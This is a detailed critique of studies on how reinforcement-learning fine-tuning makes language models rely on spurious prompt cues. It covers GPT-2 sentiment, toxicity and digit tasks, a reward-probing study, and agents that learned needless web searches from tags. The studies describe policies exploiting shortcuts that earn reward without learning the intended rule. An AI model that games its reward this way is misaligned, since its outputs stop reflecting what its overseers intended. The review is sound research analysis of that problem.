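In the task called `score`, each prompt begins with a rating out of ten. The target feature is a high rating, and the spurious feature is the word "review" after it. The ratings are random, so a glowing review may follow "2/10". These are examples of the four kinds of prompt:

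| Kind of prompt | Example | Text that earns the reward | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "both" | 9/10 review: This off-beat horror movie … | positive | yes |
| "neither" | 4/10: This one hearkens back to the … | negative | yes |
| s-only | 2/10 review: I recently visited the … | negative | only if p > 0 |
| t-only | 8/10: I have to finish watching a … | positive | never |

With p = 0, the training prompts include the word "review" when the rating is high and omit it when the rating is low. The model can earn full reward by using either the number or the word. A policy that uses the word writes a positive continuation after "2/10 review:" and a negative one after "8/10:", both wrong.

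(The paper is inconsistent about the exact threshold. A caption counts ratings above 6 as high, while the appendix starts the high ratings at 6 and lets the low ones run from 1 to 10. That upper limit is presumably a misprint, because an "8/10:" prompt could otherwise be either t-only or "neither".)

Extractability concerns only how easily the model can detect a feature, and GPT-2 could detect the word more easily than the rating (117 bits against 207). A person would still find the rating more natural to go by, since a high rating and a positive review belong together. GPT-2 had trained on IMDb reviews and may well have had some tendency to write more positively after a high rating, although Cruz and colleagues don't report whether it did.

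### The six tasks

The other tasks use different pairs of cues. The table orders them by relative MDL, starting with the task whose target feature is hardest to extract compared with the spurious feature.

| Task | Target feature (t) | Spurious feature (s) | MDL(s), bits | MDL(t), bits | Relative MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `whitespace_count` | an even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | a hyphen at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
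| `score` | a high rating | the word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| `film_vs_movie` | "film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| `#_second` | a dollar sign | a hash sign, before the dollar sign in "both" prompts | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
| `$_first` | a dollar sign | a hash sign, after the dollar sign in "both" prompts | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| `-_start` | a hyphen at the start | an even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

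Each MDL is an average over five runs of the probe, which follows the method of Lovering and colleagues.

In `film_vs_movie`, a "both" prompt starts with "A film review:", a "neither" prompt with "Movie review:", an s-only prompt with "A movie review:" and a t-only prompt with "Film review:". These prefixes mean nearly the same thing, so unlike the ratings, they give the model no hint about which sentiment to write.

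`whitespace_count` and `-_start` use the same two features with their roles reversed. Cruz and colleagues chose the number of spaces because they wanted a feature that GPT-2 practically could not extract. This pair is probably the most informative part of the design, because if the policy follows the hyphen in both tasks, it gets the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. No peculiarity of hyphens or spaces can explain that difference. The comparison is crude, however, because the hyphen is so much easier to detect than the number of spaces.

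The two tasks with symbols are even more alike. Their s-only, t-only and "neither" prompts are identical, and they differ only in whether a "both" prompt starts with "$ #" or "#$". MDL(t) drops from 127 to 107 bits when the dollar sign comes first. This makes sense because the researchers measured MDL(t) by training a probe to tell "both" prompts from s-only ones. An s-only prompt starts with a hash sign, so if a "both" prompt starts with a dollar sign, the probe can tell them apart by the first character alone. The measured extractability of the dollar sign thus depends partly on the position of the other cue. With this overlap, the six tasks contain only four distinct pairs of features.

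### Results without counter-evidence

At p = 0, nothing in the training set favours the target over the spurious feature. The extractability hypothesis predicts that the policy will follow whichever feature is easier to extract. It would therefore get high reward on s-only and t-only test prompts if the target is easier to extract, and low reward otherwise.

This is broadly what Cruz and colleagues found. The average reward on these two kinds of prompt rose with relative MDL. In `-_start`, where the target is by far the easier feature, the policy scored well on t-only prompts even though it had never seen one in training and no s-only prompt had discouraged it from relying on the spaces. They fit a logistic curve to the results and describe the evidence for both hypotheses as strong. That seems too confident for six tasks, two pairs of which share their features. The results at the ends of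 the range support the hypothesis well, but those in the middle provide little evidence about whether a small difference in extractability affects the policy.

Averaging the reward over s-only and t-only prompts also hides some of what the policies learned. A policy that writes positive text only when both features are present is always right on s-only prompts and always wrong on t-only prompts, so it averages 0.5. A policy that writes positive text when either feature is present gets the same average by being always wrong on s-only prompts and always right on t-only prompts. A policy whose sentiment is random on both kinds of prompt would also average 0.5. Cruz and colleagues also show the rewards separately, and the two sets of results differ a good deal once training includes s-only prompts.

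Distance from the starting model, rather than extractability, might explain the choice at p = 0. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) reports that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning on the model's own responses is biased towards those closest to the starting model. But the distance is measured on the new task, so at p = 0 neither it nor the KL penalty can separate a policy that follows the target from one that follows the spurious feature. The bias could still matter early in training, for instance if GPT-2 already leaned towards positive text after "9/10". The bias should then have favoured the rating in `score`, but the policy there did not score well on s-only prompts until the training included some of them.

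### Adding s-only prompts

The evidence hypothesis held up well on s-only test prompts. The more of these prompts the training set contained, the higher the reward on new ones. The amount the policy needed depended on the task:

| Task | Relative MDL | p needed for high s-only reward | s-only prompts in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `whitespace_count` | 0.19 | 0.5 | 12,288 |
| `score` | 0.57 | 0.05 | 1,229 |
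| `film_vs_movie` | 0.65 | 0.01 | 246 |
| tasks with the most extractable targets | above 1 | none | 0 |

This order matches what the two hypotheses together predict, which is that the policy needs more evidence when the target is harder to extract. In `film_vs_movie`, 246 prompts were enough. The policy would have written about 512 continuations for them over all of training, or two or three per batch. If a developer knows which cue to worry about, a fix of that size takes very few resources.

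The fivefold difference between `film_vs_movie` and `score` is weaker evidence than it looks. Their relative MDLs, 0.65 and 0.57, each have a standard deviation of 0.05, so their one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. The graphs mark only five values of p, and 0.01 and 0.05 are adjacent, so the two tasks may need almost the same amount of evidence and still fall at different marked values.

The results for t-only prompts were mixed. In `score`, more s-only prompts in training also led to higher reward on t-only prompts, so the policy had apparently learned that the reward depended on the rating. In most of the other tasks, it had not learned what the reward depended on. A policy that had learned to write negative text after "A movie review:" did not reliably write positive text after "Film review:".

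Cruz and colleagues suggest two explanations. The policy may have learned to treat "both", "neither" and s-only prompts as three separate cases, with no rule for a fourth, or it may have learned the wrong feature. A policy that requires both features, like the one in the clinic example, would produce the same pattern. The rule "Write positive text after 'A film review:' and negative text otherwise" earns full reward in training, however many s-only prompts there are.

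Cruz and colleagues suggest that `score` differed because it may be the only task in which each feature corresponds to particular tokens in a fixed position. The rating always comes first and "review", if present, comes right after it, whereas in `film_vs_movie` the "A" shifts "film" by one position. This is plausible, but the ratings, unlike the other cues, also mean something. A model trained on many reviews needs less fine-tuning to connect "8/10" with praise than to connect a dollar sign with it. Rerunning the task with the link reversed, so that high ratings call for negative text, could separate the two explanations, because the tokens would keep their positions while their meaning would hinder the policy.

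### The collapse on "both" prompts

In `whitespace_count`, a large p raised the reward on s-only prompts but sharply lowered the reward on "both" prompts, even though the policy had trained on thousands of them. Lovering and colleagues had also seen more errors at high p in supervised fine-tuning, but far smaller ones.

Cruz and colleagues think the policy ended up writing negative text after every prompt. When p is high, few training prompts contain the target, which is hard to detect anyway, so the policy may learn to behave as if the target were never there. They add that reinforcement learning may be less likely than supervised fine-tuning to reach the best policy.

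Some arithmetic supports the first part of this account and suggests that the second part may be unnecessary. Suppose the policy cannot count spaces at all and can only see whether the prompt starts with a hyphen. If there is no hyphen, the training prompt must be a "neither" prompt, and negative text is always right. If there is a hyphen, the prompt is either "both" or s-only, and the chance that positive text is right is

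[(1 − p)/2] / [(1 − p)/2 + p] = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

This falls below one half when p is greater than 1/3. Beyond that point, a policy that sees only the hyphen does better if it never writes positive text. Counting a right continuation as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average training rewards are as follows:

| p | Chance that positive text is right after a hyphen | Reward for following the hyphen, 1 − p | Reward for always writing negative text, (1 + p)/2 |
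|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Always writing negative text is therefore the best strategy at p = 0.5 for a policy that cannot detect the target. Of the values of p in the graphs, only 0.5 is above 1/3, and it is also the value at which the policy first got high reward on s-only prompts. A supervised classifier that could not count spaces would have the same reason to always answer negative. Reinforcement learning may, however, have caused the policy's failure to learn the target. Fine-tuning the same GPT-2 with labels on the same prompts would show whether it did.

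Because of the collapse, a high s-only reward means different things in different rows of the table of required evidence. In `film_vs_movie` and `score`, it means that the policy stopped treating the spurious feature as sufficient. The reward there can't be a side effect of a general shift towards negative text, because at p = 0.05 only 52.5% of prompts call for negative text. In `whitespace_count`, the policy got its high s-only reward by writing negative text everywhere. It stopped following the hyphen without learning to follow the spaces. GPT-2 may be unable to learn this target from any number of s-only prompts, so the 0.5 in that row should not be read as the amount of evidence it needs to learn a very hard target.

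A different training mix would have avoided part of the problem. If the researchers had kept "both" prompts at half of the training set and replaced only "neither" prompts with s-only ones, positive text would have remained the right response to half of all prompts and, at any p below 0.5, to most prompts with a hyphen, so a fall in the reward on "both" prompts would have needed another explanation.

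The researchers also discarded runs in which the policy did badly on "neither" prompts, reasoning that training had failed. This check removes policies that always write positive text, but it does not remove policies that always write negative text, because they do perfectly on "neither" prompts. The published results can therefore include collapse to negative text but not collapse to positive text.

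### The classifier also reads the prompt

The reward formula uses M(x + y), so the classifier scores the prompt and continuation together. Hugging Face's tutorial does the same, joining the two before computing the sentiment. The prompt makes up 16 of the 64 tokens and includes the cue. The prefix can therefore change the reward, for example if the classifier scores a text as slightly more positive when it starts with a hyphen.

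Whether this matters depends on how the prompt affects the score. In the simplest case, it adds a fixed amount, whatever the continuation. Suppose M runs from −3 to 3, a positive continuation contributes 2, a negative one contributes −2, and the prefix adds 0.5. To rescale the reward, add 3 and divide by 6. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Target | Continuation | Reward without the prefix effect | Reward with it |
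|---|---|---|---|
| absent | negative (right) | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| absent | positive (wrong) | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| present | positive (right) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| present | negative (wrong) | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The right continuation always gets 0.67 more reward than the wrong one, with or without the prefix effect. The prefix raises or lowers the reward for a given prompt, but it creates no incentive for the policy to change its output.

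The same holds with the KL penalty. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives the policy that maximises a reward minus this penalty. In the notation used here, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward increases by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt, the numerator and Z(x) are both multiplied by exp(f(x)/β), and the factor cancels. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied responses: two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

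The argument holds even though GPT-2 cannot choose its response to each prompt independently, as this formula assumes it can. The training prompts are fixed, so the extra term adds the same average amount to every possible policy's reward and does not change how the policies rank. The term can still add noise while the critic is learning which prompts tend to score high.

It does, however, change the measured reward on the test prompts. In the table, a policy that always writes the right kind of text scores 0.75 on prompts without the target and 0.92 on prompts with it, though it behaves equally well on both. This could distort comparisons between tasks. For example, the hyphen is the spurious feature in `whitespace_count` and the target in `-_start`. If the classifier scores a hyphen as slightly positive, the reward on s-only prompts goes down in `whitespace_count` and the reward on t-only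 prompts goes up in `-_start`, which widens the gap in the direction the extractability hypothesis predicts. A hyphen probably moves the score very little, far too little to make a policy that is usually wrong look usually right, but Cruz and colleagues don't report how the classifier responds to the prefixes. Trends within a task are more reliable, because a fixed prefix effect is the same at every value of p.

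An interaction, in which the prefix changes how much the *continuation* affects the score, would be more serious. Suppose the classifier gives little weight to the text after "9/10", so that a positive continuation gets an M of 2.8 and a negative one 2.0. The reward for the positive continuation, which is the right one here, is then only 0.13 higher than for the negative one, instead of 0.67. Under the formula above, with β held at 0.2, training would ideally multiply the odds of positive over negative text by only about 2, instead of about 28.

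Ratings are the only cue in these tasks for which there is good reason to suspect this. IMDb reviewers sometimes mention their rating in the text, and classifiers trained on the reviews learn to use it. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) made small automatic edits that flipped a classifier's prediction. Edits that made the prediction positive tended to remove low ratings and insert high ones. In one example, the prediction became negative although the edited text was still overwhelmingly positive, so the classifier may have ignored everything except the number. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) also notes that changing a review's rating often flips the predicted label. Neither paper tested the classifier that Cruz and colleagues used, but that classifier was trained on the same collection of reviews.

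In `score`, such a habit would have two effects. First, a high rating would raise M when the reward is M, and a low rating would lower M when the reward is −M, so the rating would raise the reward on all four kinds of prompt. A policy could then look better on s-only and t-only prompts than its continuations justify. Second, the difference in reward between right and wrong continuations might shrink, which would slow learning. Some of the evidence the policy seemed to need in `score` could therefore reflect a weak incentive rather than the difficulty of reading the rating. Neither effect explains why the reward on t-only prompts rose with p, since the classifier was the same throughout.

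An interaction with the *spurious* feature would be a more serious problem for the design. If the word "review" made the classifier more sensitive to the text after it, the policy would have a stronger incentive on prompts containing the word, and the reward would partly explain why the policy attended to it. There is no reason to think this happened with "review", "A" or a hash sign. It would be easy to check by scoring a fixed set of continuations after each of the four kinds of prefix and seeing whether the gap between positive and negative text changes. Scoring the continuation alone would remove the problem.

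## Toxicity, a larger model and digit strings: how far the result repeats

The six film-review tasks share one reward, one model and only four pairs of cues, so the link between extractability and reliance might hold only for them. Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxicity in place of sentiment, then with a larger GPT-2, and finally with a small network that writes digits. The digit version, which they present in an appendix as a toy illustration, is arguably the best check of the three, because its reward is a simple count that no cue in the prompt can affect.

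### Toxicity

In the toxicity runs, GPT-2 reads a prompt of 8 tokens and adds 24 more, half the lengths in the film-review tasks. The training set has 19,968 prompts. Training again covers 51,200 in total, so each prompt comes up about two and a half times. There are four tasks:

| Task | t-only prompt | s-only prompt | "both" prompt | "neither" prompt | MDL(s), bits | MDL(t), bits | Relative MDL |
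|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `whitespace_count` | even number of spaces | starts with a hyphen | hyphen and even number | odd number of spaces | 245 | 829 | 0.29 |
| `score` | "8/10: " | "2/10 prompt: " | "8/10 prompt: " | "2/10: " | 96 | 216 | 0.45 |
| `whitespace_start` | starts with a space | starts with a full stop | space, then full stop | unchanged | 282 | 137 | 2.06 |
| `-_start` | starts with a hyphen | even number of spaces | hyphen and even number | odd number of spaces | 851 | 249 | 3.42 |

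Only `whitespace_start` uses a new pair of cues. The `score` task has the word "prompt" where the film-review version had "review", and the two tasks with hyphens are unchanged. The researchers sometimes added a space or the word "So:" to the front of the text to make the number of spaces even or odd.

The space count is defined over the first 11 tokens, but a toxicity prompt has only 8. The researchers may have counted over fewer tokens, or they may have counted before cutting the text to 8 tokens. In the second case, the policy would not have seen some of the spaces that determined the reward, and no amount of training could have taught it the target reliably.

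The leading space raises a different problem. GPT-2's tokeniser normally joins a space to whatever follows it, so the space changes the token for the full stop in a "both" prompt and the token for the first word in a t-only prompt. For MDL(t), the probe only had to separate "both" prompts from s-only ones, which here means telling two full-stop tokens apart. That is easy, but it is a poor guide to how easily GPT-2 can detect a space before an arbitrary word, as t-only prompts require.

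The paper omits most details of the toxicity reward. It gives the prompt lengths, training settings, cues and MDL values, and links to the code, but it doesn't name the toxicity classifier or the source of the prompts. The only formula it prints for a natural-language reward is the one for sentiment. Presumably toxic text earns the reward when the target is present and harmless text earns it when the target is absent, or the other way round. The paper also doesn't say whether the classifier scored the prompt along with the continuation, as the sentiment classifier did, or which copy of GPT-2 the training started from. The starting copy would matter if it hardly ever wrote toxic text.

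With no s-only prompts in training, the average reward on s-only and t-only test prompts again rose with relative MDL. However, two of the tasks have a relative MDL below 0.5 and the other two are above 2, so the result is a comparison of two pairs. If extractability made no difference, the two tasks with the easier targets would still have the two highest average rewards one time in six.

Extractability depends on the surrounding text as well as on the cue. For the hyphen and the spaces, relative MDL was 0.19 or 5.64 in film reviews, depending on which was the target, but 0.29 or 3.42 here. The three tasks that appear in both experiments stayed in the same order. To predict what a policy will do with a cue, someone would still have to measure MDL on the policy's training prompts.

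### The larger GPT-2

The film-review experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters. Cruz and colleagues also ran them on gpt2-large, which has about 774 million, and found the correlation again. But they lacked the hardware to measure MDL in the larger model, so they plotted its rewards against the small model's MDL values.

The borrowed values are much less reliable near the middle of the graph than at its ends. The tasks with hyphens and spaces are at the two ends, and the borrowed values could put them in the wrong order only if counting spaces were easier for gpt2-large than detecting a hyphen, which is hard to believe. Closer to the middle, `film_vs_movie` has a relative MDL of 0.65 in the small model, and a moderate change in either feature's MDL would move it past 1.

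The borrowed MDL values also rule out the most interesting use of a second model. The extractability hypothesis predicts that if a larger network can extract a hard target more easily, it will need fewer s-only prompts to adopt that target. Testing this requires MDL values from both models. The experiment shows only that roughly the same tasks go wrong in a model six times the size, which is a useful but weaker finding.

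### Digit strings

For the last test, the researchers took the four target features from the supervised digit experiment by Lovering and colleagues and trained a transformer with 4 layers and 15 million parameters. The prompt is a string of ten digits, and the network writes five more. If the target feature is present, PPO rewards rising digits, and if it is absent, falling ones:

R(x, y) = inc(y)/4 if t(x) = 1

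R(x, y) = dec(y)/4 if t(x) = 0

Here inc(y) is the number of steps in the output that go up, and dec(y) is the number that go down. Five digits have four steps between them, so the reward ranges from 0 to 1.

If the target is "the first two digits are equal", the prompt 7753121908 contains it, so the output should rise. If the network writes 3 5 5 8 2, two of the four steps go up (3 to 5 and 5 to 8), and the reward is 0.5. If the prompt had begun with two different digits, the same output would have earned 0.25, because only the step from 8 to 2 goes down. The output 1 3 4 7 9 rises at every step, so it earns 1 when the target is present and 0 when it is absent. Random digits average 0.45 in both cases, because a tenth of the steps between them are level and the rest are equally likely to go up or down.

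The spurious feature is always the presence of a 2. All the examples in this table are "both" prompts:

| Target feature | Example | MDL(s), bits | MDL(t), bits | Relative MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains a 1 | 0792551434 | 214 | 213 | 1.01 |
| first two digits equal | 7753121908 | 213 | 404 | 0.53 |
| two neighbouring digits equal | 3499215785 | 215 | 514 | 0.42 |
| first and last digits equal | 6916736256 | 215 | 741 | 0.29 |

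In the supervised version, three of the four ratios were nearly identical, at 0.001 or 0.002. The ratios are probably better spread here because the vocabulary is smaller. Lovering and colleagues used 50,000 symbols, so a network that compares the first symbol with the last has 50,000 possible matches to learn, while with digits there are ten. This makes the hard targets only moderately hard, so the tasks are more informative about intermediate cases. But they cover only half of the range, because the target is never clearly easier to extract than the 2.

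When the target was the presence of a 1, the policy got a reward above 0.9 with an s-only rate of 0.1. (The graph marks rates of 0.05 and 0.2 but not 0.1, so the 0.1 may be a reading between two points or a misprint.) When the target was that the first and last digits match, the policy did not get a high reward on s-only or t-only prompts at that rate, and it needed much more evidence to come close to the maximum.

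PPO seems to have needed more counter-evidence than supervised training did. Lovering and colleagues' network made no errors when its target was the 1 once the s-only rate reached 0.001. If the digit runs used the paper's general setting of 51,200 prompts, a rate of 0.1 means about 5,120 encounters with an s-only prompt, compared with 200 s-only examples in the supervised dataset. The criteria differ, but the one for PPO, a reward above 0.9, is if anything looser than the supervised criterion of zero errors.

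Cruz and colleagues list two further differences from supervised training. Rewards on "neither" and "both" prompts varied more, and performance on t-only prompts was worse when the target was hard to extract. They attribute both to the difficulty of finding the best policy by reinforcement learning. They may be right, but the training method was not the only thing that changed. The supervised experiment used an LSTM that picks a label, while the reinforcement learning experiment used a transformer that writes a sequence, and their vocabularies differ in size by a factor of 5,000. The supervised networks also did badly on t-only sequences when the target was hard to extract, so the second difference is only one of degree. Training the same transformer to label the same digit strings would show how much of the difference comes from PPO.

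The reward on "both" prompts again dropped sharply with hard targets and a large share of s-only prompts, as it had in `whitespace_count`. The earlier arithmetic still applies, with the 2 in place of the hyphen and falling digits in place of negative text. Partial credit doesn't change the threshold of one third, because the expected reward is linear in the number of rises, so a mixture of rises and falls never beats the better of the two extremes. Since this network was never trained on film reviews or hyphens, the collapse was probably not specific to GPT-2.

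### Could the design have produced the correlation?

Some of the study's weaknesses might have created the correlation on their own, which makes them more serious than those that only limit how far it generalises.

The abstract calls the correlations statistically significant, but the paper gives no coefficients or p-values, only logistic curves with 95% bands. How easily a perfect match with relative MDL could arise by chance depends on the number of tasks. Six tasks can be ordered in 720 ways, so a chance match would be very unlikely, but four tasks can be ordered in only 24. For gpt2-large, the graphs of reward against p show just three tasks, and if the correlation rests on those three, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Repeated runs of one task don't help, because they add no new values of relative MDL. The experiments also aren't independent, since they reuse one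 another's cues. The natural-language experiments contain five distinct pairs of features, and the digit experiment contains four.

The choice of the extreme tasks is a bigger worry. The two tasks that use the number of spaces, which is practically unextractable, are at the ends of both the sentiment and toxicity graphs. Because a policy can't follow a feature it can't detect, these two points would make the graphs slope upwards even if moderate differences in extractability had no effect. The evidence that extractability matters *by degrees* therefore has to come from the four sentiment tasks and two toxicity tasks in between, and from the digit strings, where the network can partly learn even the hardest target.

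Position in the prompt might also explain some of the results, since a policy might favour a mark at the very start for reasons other than how easy it is to detect. In four of the six sentiment tasks, the feature that comes first is also the easier one to extract, so both explanations make the same prediction. The exceptions are `score`, where the rating comes first but the word after it is easier to extract, and `#_second`, where a hash sign precedes the more extractable dollar sign. In both, the behaviour on s-only prompts fits extractability better. The digit strings are also evidence against position, because the policy followed a 2 that could be anywhere in the prompt over two equal digits at the start.

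Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that scored badly on "neither" prompts. They don't report how many, and they defend the practice on the grounds that developers normally keep only models that improve on their starting point. The filter doesn't favor either policies that follow the target or policies that follow the spurious feature, because both write the right text after a "neither" prompt. At p = 0 it mainly removes policies that always write positive text, which average about 0.5 over s-only and t-only prompts. Removing them moves the remaining averages further apart and can make the curve look steeper, but it can't determine the curve's direction unless training failed in a lopsided way in particular tasks.

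Two objections to the earlier experiments are weaker here. The circularity in the supervised grammar experiment doesn't arise at p = 0, because a policy that never trains on s-only prompts doesn't have to learn to distinguish them from "both" prompts. The sentiment classifier may react to the cue itself, but the digit strings avoid this problem because their reward depends only on the output and the target.

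These results do not establish whether extractability causes a policy to rely on one feature over another, a question Lovering and colleagues also left open. Cruz and colleagues suggest preventing reliance on unwanted features through *concept erasure*, which disrupts a model's representation of a chosen feature. Concept erasure could also test for causation, though they did not run that experiment. If erasing the hyphen from GPT-2's representations before PPO made the policy adopt a harder target with fewer s-only prompts, that would show that extractability affects which feature the policy relies on.

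### Limits on scope

The remaining weaknesses could not have produced the correlation, but they leave open whether it holds elsewhere. Both sizes of GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, and each experiment has only one spurious feature. Real prompts have many, and a policy that gives up one cue after enough counterexamples might move to the next easiest. A realistic dataset may therefore need more evidence than these experiments did, though nobody has measured how much more.

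The reward also came from a fixed classifier, and no people judged the policy's responses during training. At p = 0, fresh judgements of responses to the training prompts could not distinguish a policy that follows the target from one that follows the tag either, so the lack of human judges matters less than it might seem. The fixed classifier does, however, prevent the reward itself from coming to depend on the cue. Cruz and colleagues say only that their results "lend credence" to similar biases in training on human or AI feedback, which seems about right.

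Results are more mixed for other kinds of post-training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preference data without PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). They tested mathematical reasoning, instructions with constraints and questions about documents, with the degree of spurious correlation in the data set at 10% or 90%. Models often did worse at 90%, but the effect depended on the task, and no method was the most robust on all of them.

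### Looking for the reward inside the model

All of this evidence is behavioural. The researchers change the prompt and see what the policy writes. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, instead looked for traces of the reward inside models tuned for sentiment and for toxicity, and compared what they found with the actual reward. They studied how faithfully a model learns the reward it trained on, and did not plant a spurious feature.

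For sentiment, Marks and colleagues chose a reward in which each word's contribution is known. The VADER lexicon lists words with scores from −4 to +4, each the average of ten people's ratings. The reward for a text is the sum of its words' scores divided by 5, limited to the range −10 to 10. A review containing "great" (3.1) and "bad" (−2.5), and no other listed words, gets a reward of (3.1 − 2.5)/5 = 0.12. They used PPO with this reward to train three small models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, to continue film reviews.

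To read the reward back out of a model, they went through these steps:

1. They picked the five layers whose weights had changed most during training, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features.
2. They wrote sets of three sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful".
3. They measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" lie from those for "okay", and put a minus sign in front of the distance for the negative word.
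4. They trained a linear probe to predict this signed distance from the activations, rescaled its predictions to the range of the reward, and compared them with the lexicon.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
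|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 | not given | not given |

Marks and colleagues describe the correlation for Pythia-160m as high, but a tau of 0.093 means that, ties aside, the probe puts about 55% of word pairs in the right order, where guessing gets 50%. Among negative words alone, they report a significant correlation in two of the three models, but the p-values are 0.081 and 0.078, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They suggest that either the scores are too fine-grained for a linear probe to recover or the models never learned them. The probe for Pythia-160m was more accurate on words the model writes often, which supports the second explanation.

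The two halves of the table are also hard to reconcile. If a probe gives 82% of positive words and 91% of negative words the right sign, it should put most positive words above most negative ones. On a list with equal numbers of each, that would give a tau above 0.3 even if the order within each group were random. The researchers may have computed tau on a very unbalanced set of words, and they say that the probe's training data were highly imbalanced. Whatever the reason, neither number should be given much weight on its own.

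For the toxicity task, they used DPO to train the same three models and Gemma-2b on pairs where the more toxic response is preferred. They also trained the four models in the opposite direction, to be helpful and harmless. The probe now only had to classify a text's activations as positive or negative, and it was at least 99.8% accurate for every model in both tasks.

These accuracies don't show whether a model has learned to favour toxic text or to avoid it, so they are weaker evidence that the models had absorbed the reward than they appear. Llama-3-8b, a larger language model, graded existing texts for toxicity, danger and bias and rewrote them to be better or worse. For the toxicity-tuned models, the researchers swapped the positive and negative labels, but a probe that separates two classes is equally accurate whichever one is called "positive". The results therefore show that both kinds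 of model represent the difference between toxic and harmless text, or at least some difference in style that the rewriting introduced. The sign of the reward came from the researchers' labels, and in the sentiment task from the minus sign in step 3.

A model without this training might well pass the same test. Pre-training text contains a lot of praise and abuse, and Marks and colleagues don't report what their probes find in the models before tuning. The untrained probe in the table is a check on the probe and doesn't measure what training added to the model. Marks and colleagues did compare tuned and untuned models in one side experiment, which used the same DistilBERT sentiment classifier as Cruz and colleagues. GPT-4 described 50 features of Pythia-70m, and 21 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films after tuning, compared with 13 before. Marks and colleagues doubt that the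 untuned model has so many features for film opinions, noting that GPT-4 was given activations only from film reviews.

The researchers' best evidence that a model *uses* the features they found comes from setting to zero those that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the sentiment task and measuring the average reward of 1,000 continuations. The average fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. The effects are modest, and the paper reports no control with an equal number of unrelated features removed.

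To find out what the reward added to a model, researchers need to compare it with the model from before training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) does this with a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared set of features for several models. The paper compares a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after reinforcement learning, to distinguish features the base model already had from those that training introduced. The same comparison on a policy like those of Cruz and colleagues could show whether PPO builds a new detector for the hyphen or connects an existing one to the choice of sentiment.

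## Tool-using agents: a tag in the prompt that triggers a needless search

GPT-2 lost reward whenever it followed the wrong cue on a test prompt, because the reward measured the sentiment of its text. An agent, here a language model that can call tools such as a search engine, may follow a wrong cue without losing reward. If a tag in the prompt makes it search the web before solving an equation, it can ignore the results and still answer correctly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to make such needless searches from a reward that depended only on the final answer.

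### Training and measurement

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions from Natural Questions, where a web search usually helps, and half were math problems from DeepMath, where Python can do the calculation. The model could write a search query or Python code partway through its response, and the software ran the query or code and returned the result. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

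In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one kind. They used three cues for the factual questions: the prefix "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction after the question to put the final answer inside answer tags. For the maths problems, they used three cues that suggest programming: the tag "[CODE]", a header from a Python notebook, and "#!/usr/bin/python3", a line that opens many Python scripts. None of the six affects whether a question needs a tool.

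For the first three cues, the target feature is that the question needs a web search. Tagged factual questions are "both" prompts and untagged maths problems are "neither" prompts, so p = 0. A maths problem with the tag is s-only, and the agent first met one in the tests. There it got each maths problem twice, with the cue and without it, and the researchers subtracted one search rate from the other:

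search effect = search rate with the cue − search rate without the cue

Since the problem is the same both times, its topic and difficulty can't explain a difference. The cue's wording could still explain one if "web index" makes any model more likely to search, so the last column of the table gives this difference for an agent trained on the same questions without cues.

| Cue in training | Test problems | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Search effect, points | Search effect in an agent trained without cues |
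|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web-index prefix | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| web-index prefix | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
| answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |
| reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +1.0 |
| reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +1.4 |

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was not used in training, so the habit carried over to new material. For two of the three cues, it was stronger on GSM8K.

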